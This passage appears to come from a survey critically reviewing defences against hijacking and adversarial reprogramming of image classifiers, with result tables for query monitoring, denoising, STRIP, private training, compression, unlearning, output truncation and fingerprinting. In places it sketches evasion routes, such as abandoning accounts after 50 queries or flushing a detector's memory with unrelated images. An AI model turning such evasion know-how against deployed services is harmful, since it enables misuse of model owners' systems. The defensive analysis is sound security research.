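| Victim and new task | Starting point | Queries | Blocked accounts | Share of possible detections, % | Accuracy on new task, % |
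|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, skin lesions | From scratch | 51,480 | 980 | 97.1 | 79.7 |
| AlexNet, skin lesions | Program for ResNet50 | 4,680 | 78 | 85.0 | 78.7 |
| ResNet50, eye disease | From scratch | 134,400 | 2,237 | 84.9 | 78.2 |
| ResNet50, eye disease | Program for AlexNet | 14,400 | 193 | 68.4 | 77.6 |

The detection percentages are shares of the maximum number of alarms the detector could have raised. It needs 50 stored queries before it can flag the next one, so it can raise at most one alarm per 51 queries. At the 97.1% in the first row, the attacker lost an account about every 53 queries.

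An attacker who starts from another network's program loses about a twelfth as many accounts (78 instead of 980) and reaches almost the same accuracy. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the defence is still effective in this case, since their measure of its effectiveness falls only from 97.1% to 85.0% on the skin lesions.

The true number of accounts may be much higher in every row. The 51,480 queries are exactly 66 for each of the 780 test images, but the attack as described trains on 7,800 images for ten passes. That would take about 5.1 million queries and, at the same rate of detection, nearly 100,000 accounts.

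An attacker could also avoid detection by abandoning each account after 50 queries. This would take about as many accounts as waiting to be blocked, so in practice the defence works like a limit of 50 similar queries per account. That limit would stop few attackers if opening an account takes only an email address, but it could stop most if the service checks a payment card.

Zheng and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it, and they assumed the detector had unlimited memory. If its memory were limited, an attacker could send unrelated pictures between hijacking queries until the detector discarded the earlier queries. The false alarm rate is also uncertain because ImageNet pictures are unusually varied. A factory that photographs the same part all day would send long runs of near-identical images and might lose its account.

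Some attackers never send a long run of similar queries. SnatchML needs only one ordinary photograph per question. The method in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* sends each training image once and does the rest on the attacker's computer. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute a program without sending any queries, although thousands of later queries with the same frame might still look suspiciously alike.

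BADAAS should be much easier to catch. It applies 32 masks to every face in its sample in each generation and changes part of the sample only every 50 generations, so the victim receives at least 1,600 altered copies of each face. Cerreta and Costa expect query monitoring to make their attack substantially harder. They mention Blacklight, a defence that finds near-duplicate queries by comparing compact codes computed from them, but did not test BADAAS against it.

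### Changing the image before the model sees it

An owner can slightly alter every incoming image instead of looking for suspicious queries. Cerreta and Costa tested this on finished BADAAS masks by shifting the image a few pixels, blurring it, compressing it and changing its brightness. Accuracy fell by at most 2.1 percentage points. Their masks consist of large blocks of colour and brightness, which survive such changes. A pattern with a separate value for every pixel is probably more fragile, as the failed phone photograph in *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming* suggested.

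These were fixed changes, applied after the search had ended. Random changes during the search would make the same mask score differently each time, which could lead the genetic algorithm to select worse masks. Cerreta and Costa did not test this, or report how much the changes would reduce the content filter's performance on its original task.

A stronger version of the idea does stop the Chameleon attacks. Salem and colleagues trained a denoising autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on clean CIFAR-10 pictures. The autoencoder reproduces ordinary content but tends to lose marks that were absent from its training images. When they passed every query through it, attack success fell to 11.1% for hidden digits and 18.4% for hidden faces, close to the rates expected from guessing.

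Accuracy on the original task also fell, by 37.2 percentage points for one hijacked classifier and 41.6 for the other. They had scored 89.2% and 85.9% on CIFAR-10, so they would now score about 52% and 44%. Few owners would accept that loss to remove a task they don't know is there.

Salem and colleagues put the autoencoder in front of models trained on sharp images, so the models had to classify redrawn images unlike those in their training data. They suggest denoising the training images as well but report no results for it. This might reduce accuracy much less, because the model would be trained on the kind of images it has to classify. It might also prevent the model from learning the hidden marks.

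### Poisoned data and the models it produces

The easiest defence against the Chameleon attacks is to check the training labels, because most of the camouflaged pictures are obviously mislabelled. Checking the labels does not affect accuracy. An owner who has already trained the model needs another way to tell whether a query is part of a hijacking task, and researchers have tried using the model's confidence.

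Salem and colleagues considered rejecting queries when the entropy of the model's output is above or below some threshold. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities across the classes. With ten classes, it is 0 if one class has all the probability and about 2.3 if every class has a tenth. But the values for clean and camouflaged images overlapped, so a filter would reject many legitimate queries. This overlap is unsurprising, since training on the poisoned data makes the model as confident on camouflaged images as on clean ones. The owner would also need examples of camouflaged images to choose the threshold.

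STRIP, a defence against backdoors, lays other pictures over the query and measures the entropy of the model's answers. An ordinary picture becomes hard to recognise, so the answers vary and entropy is high. A backdoor trigger often still produces the same label under the overlays, so entropy is low.

In 2026, Shi and colleagues tested STRIP on a CIFAR-10 model that their osmosis distillation attack had hijacked to read digits. The entropy of the model's predictions for attack images closely matched that for clean ones. They explain that STRIP's overlay destroys the fine marks that encode the digit, so the predictions vary just as they do for clean images.

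The paper presents STRIP's failure to detect the attack as evidence of robustness, but this evidence is weak because STRIP looks for a trigger and the attack has none. The paper's explanation for the failure also points to a weakness in the attack. If laying another picture over a query destroys the attack's marks, denoising or blurring the query might destroy them too, and the model's owner would not have to detect anything.

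Shi and colleagues also tried differentially private training as a defence, which limits how much the model can learn from any one example. At each step, it shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. A smaller privacy budget, ε, gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

They trained ResNet-18 with six budgets from 0.5 to 16. At the strictest budget, accuracy on both tasks fell to about chance or below. Both tasks began to recover at a budget of 4 and were close to their undefended accuracy at 8. None of the six budgets removed the hijacking task while keeping the original one.

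Private training is poorly suited to defending against osmosis distillation. It can reduce the influence of a few unusual examples among many ordinary ones, but here every training image carries both tasks, so the noise it adds affects both equally. The training set is also tiny, and noise does more damage when there are fewer examples to average it out. The result is therefore weak evidence about how private training would perform against an attack that poisons a small part of a large dataset.

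Mixing in enough real images works better for people who use distilled data, since it weakens the hijacking task and improves the original one. But people use distilled data to avoid needing much real data.

### Making the model learn less

SnatchML poisons nothing and sends ordinary pictures, so the defences above have nothing to find. Ghorbel and colleagues instead tried to remove the information that it uses. Their first method follows from their view that oversized networks learn more than they need. The owner chooses the network that minimises

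α × loss on the original task + β × number of weights

where α and β set the balance between accuracy and size. They tried 14 widths, from a tenth to three quarters of the standard number of channels per layer, and picked the best compromise for each design. They call this compression. The table shows their results for ResNet-9 at a tenth of its normal width, in per cent.

| Hijacking task | Original task, before and after | SnatchML with logits, before and after | SnatchML with features, before and after |
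|---|---|---|---|
| Identify people (CK+) | 93.7 → 93.5 | 25.7 → 21.7 | 29.3 → 29.4 |
| Identify 40 people (Olivetti) | 93.7 → 93.5 | 23.2 → 14.4 | 47.9 → 35.9 |
| Viral or bacterial pneumonia | 85.3 → 85.1 | 76.4 → 54.1 | 78.7 → 75.6 |

The cost to the original task is negligible, and the owner gets a network with roughly a hundredth of the weights, which is cheaper to run. An outsider who sees only the logits loses 38% of their accuracy on the Olivetti faces and 29% on pneumonia, where the result is now close to a coin toss. (The text of the paper swaps these two percentages.)

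An attacker who can read the features loses much less. Hijacking through the features still reaches 75.6% accuracy on pneumonia and is as accurate as before on CK+. This matters because SnatchML best suits a company that misuses a vendor's model, and such a company has access to the features. Results for the other designs were also less encouraging. A small convolutional network became slightly easier to hijack for pneumonia through its logits, with accuracy rising from 54.4% to 56.4%.

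Compression could never remove everything, because even untrained networks pass on enough information to tell many faces apart. Removing a particular task requires training against it, and this is the aim of the second method, meta-unlearning. The owner first takes a step that improves the original task, then a step that makes the hijacking task worse:

θ′ = θ − α × ∇L_original(θ)

θ ← θ + β × ∇L_hijacking(θ′)

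θ stands for the model's weights, each L is the loss on one of the tasks, and α and β (1 and 0.01 in the experiments) are step sizes. As printed, the second line starts from the old weights, which discards the update made in the first. Training that way would not teach the model its original task, so the actual code presumably continues from θ′.

The owner has to know in advance which task to remove and needs labelled examples of it. A vendor who wanted to remove identity recognition from an emotion model would have to collect photographs labelled by identity.

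Ghorbel and colleagues tested the result against SnatchML and against a stronger attacker who trains a second network for the hijacking task. The figures are percentage accuracies before and after unlearning.

| Original task → hijacking task | Victim model | Original task | Trained network | SnatchML, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion → identity | Small convolutional network | 94 → 67 | 84 → 12 | 29 → 33 |
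| Emotion → identity | ResNet-9 | 95 → 62 | 41 → 11 | 21 → 27 |
| Emotion → identity | MobileNet | 93 → 77 | 65 → 50 | 24 → 23 |
| Gender → ethnicity | Small convolutional network | 87 → 65 | 51 → 15 | 29 → 27 |
| Pneumonia → type of pneumonia | Small convolutional network | 80.3 → 62.5 | 70.0 → 37.9 | 54.3 → 62.0 |
| Pneumonia → type of pneumonia | ResNet-9 | 83.0 → 84.3 | 64.8 → 65.1 | 60.2 → 63.1 |

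The trained network's accuracy collapsed in several cases, but SnatchML's barely changed and sometimes rose. The small emotion model also lost 27 percentage points on its original task, and the largest falls in the trained network's accuracy all came with heavy losses on the original task. Where the model stayed accurate on its original task, as in the last row, unlearning had no effect on either attack.

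SnatchML apparently survived because the unlearning taught the model to give the wrong answer instead of removing the information. There are only two classes for type of pneumonia, so an attacker who gets 37.9% right could reverse every answer and get 62.1%. SnatchML scored 62.0% on the same model. Maximising a loss encourages this behaviour because the loss is highest when a model is confident and wrong, and a model has to tell the classes apart to be consistently wrong. A better target would be outputs that are the same for both types.

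The low scores also cast doubt on the fall from 84% to 12%. If an attacker trained a new network on the altered model's outputs, it should learn the reversal. Results below chance therefore suggest that Ghorbel and colleagues tested the network that the unlearning had targeted, and a new one might do considerably better.

Cerreta and Costa propose removing demographic bias from a model because they believe BADAAS exploits it. They concede that this would not help their own digit classifier, which has no such bias. They also suggest that, before deployment, owners apply systematic changes to test images and look for consistent shifts in the model's answers. This might reveal a weakness, but the owner would still have to fix it.

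### Returning less

An owner can limit the output customers see without changing the model. When Ghorbel and colleagues tested SnatchML against an ImageNet classifier, its accuracy levelled off once the attacker could see about the top 100 logits, and was lower with only the top ten or the top one.

A service that cuts the list of scores it returns from 1,000 to 100 gains almost no protection against hijacking. It would have to return ten or fewer. Returning fewer scores does not make the classifier less accurate, and most customers of a photo classifier probably need only the first few labels. Customers who use the scores to decide which cases a person should check, as a hospital might, would lose more.

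Returning only the top label would also stop *CAMH* as published and the gradient estimates of Tsai and colleagues, because both need scores. It would not stop the Chameleon attacks, the labels-only attack on text classifiers, or an adversarial program computed with the model's weights, all of which need only the top label. It also would not restrict a company that runs a vendor's model on its own computers, since the company can read anything the model computes.

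Cerreta and Costa suggest that calibration, a milder option, might weaken the signal that guides their search. The usual method divides every logit by the same number before the softmax, to make an overconfident model's probabilities more realistic. With logits of 4 and 1, dividing by 2 changes the probabilities from 95% and 5% to 82% and 18%. The order of the labels stays the same, so a finished mask would work as well as before. SnatchML would also be unaffected if the attacker received the divided logits, because dividing them all by the same number does not change which reference is nearest.

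Cerreta and Costa tested only one defence against their attack, altering the images, so their evidence does not support their conclusion that nobody can currently counter it effectively. Query monitoring looks much more promising against an attack that sends millions of near-duplicate queries.

### Restricting reuse and tracing stolen models

Non-transferable learning is meant to restrict a model's uses in advance. The owner trains the model to do well on one kind of data and badly either on particular kinds the owner wants to exclude or on anything unlike the owner's own data. For example, a model might read printed digits but fail on handwritten ones.

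This is a natural defence against someone who takes a model and applies it to the same task elsewhere. It is less suited to hijacking, because a hijacker doesn't need the victim's labels to be right. Reprogramming works on an animal classifier even though it labels every handwritten digit incorrectly. To stop SnatchML, the model would have to give nearly the same output for all excluded inputs, leaving the attacker no differences to compare. Even then, camouflaged images might pass as the owner's kind of data.

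Fingerprinting helps an owner show that a suspicious model is a stolen copy. *UniReFP* addresses the case where a thief keeps most of a stolen vision model but replaces its output module. For example, a model that named the object in a picture might now outline it. Older fingerprinting methods compare the two models' outputs directly, which is impossible when one returns a label and the other an outline.

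*UniReFP* avoids this by using groups of images. The owner takes ten groups of ten pictures and adjusts each picture slightly so that, within a group, the protected model produces similar answers and internal features, while independently trained models give varied answers. To test a suspect model, the owner submits the 100 pictures, lists the kinds of object each answer mentions, and measures how well the lists agree within each group. Strong agreement suggests a copy, because the thief has kept the part of the network that produces similar features for the pictures in a group.

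The experiments covered 18 combinations of dataset, original task and new task. The AUC, here the chance that a stolen model scores higher than an independent one, was above 0.8 in all of them and at least 0.97 in 13. It fell to about 0.74 in some tests where the thief also removed part of the network before adapting it. The method was unreliable against distillation, in which the thief trains a new model to imitate the stolen one. The AUC in those tests ranged from 0.26 to nearly 1, and for one pet classifier it was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

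An AUC of 0.8 means that an innocent model looks more like a copy than a real copy does in one comparison out of five. That may be enough to justify an investigation but not a public accusation. The stolen models in these experiments classified the same categories of object as the originals, so the results don't show how well detection works when a thief turns a pet classifier into a skin lesion classifier.

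None of this would detect a model hijacked on the owner's own computers. A fingerprint test would only confirm whose model it is, which the owner already knows. The owner needs to find out which customer is misusing it. The owner can at least block that customer's account or change the model, neither of which would affect a stolen copy.
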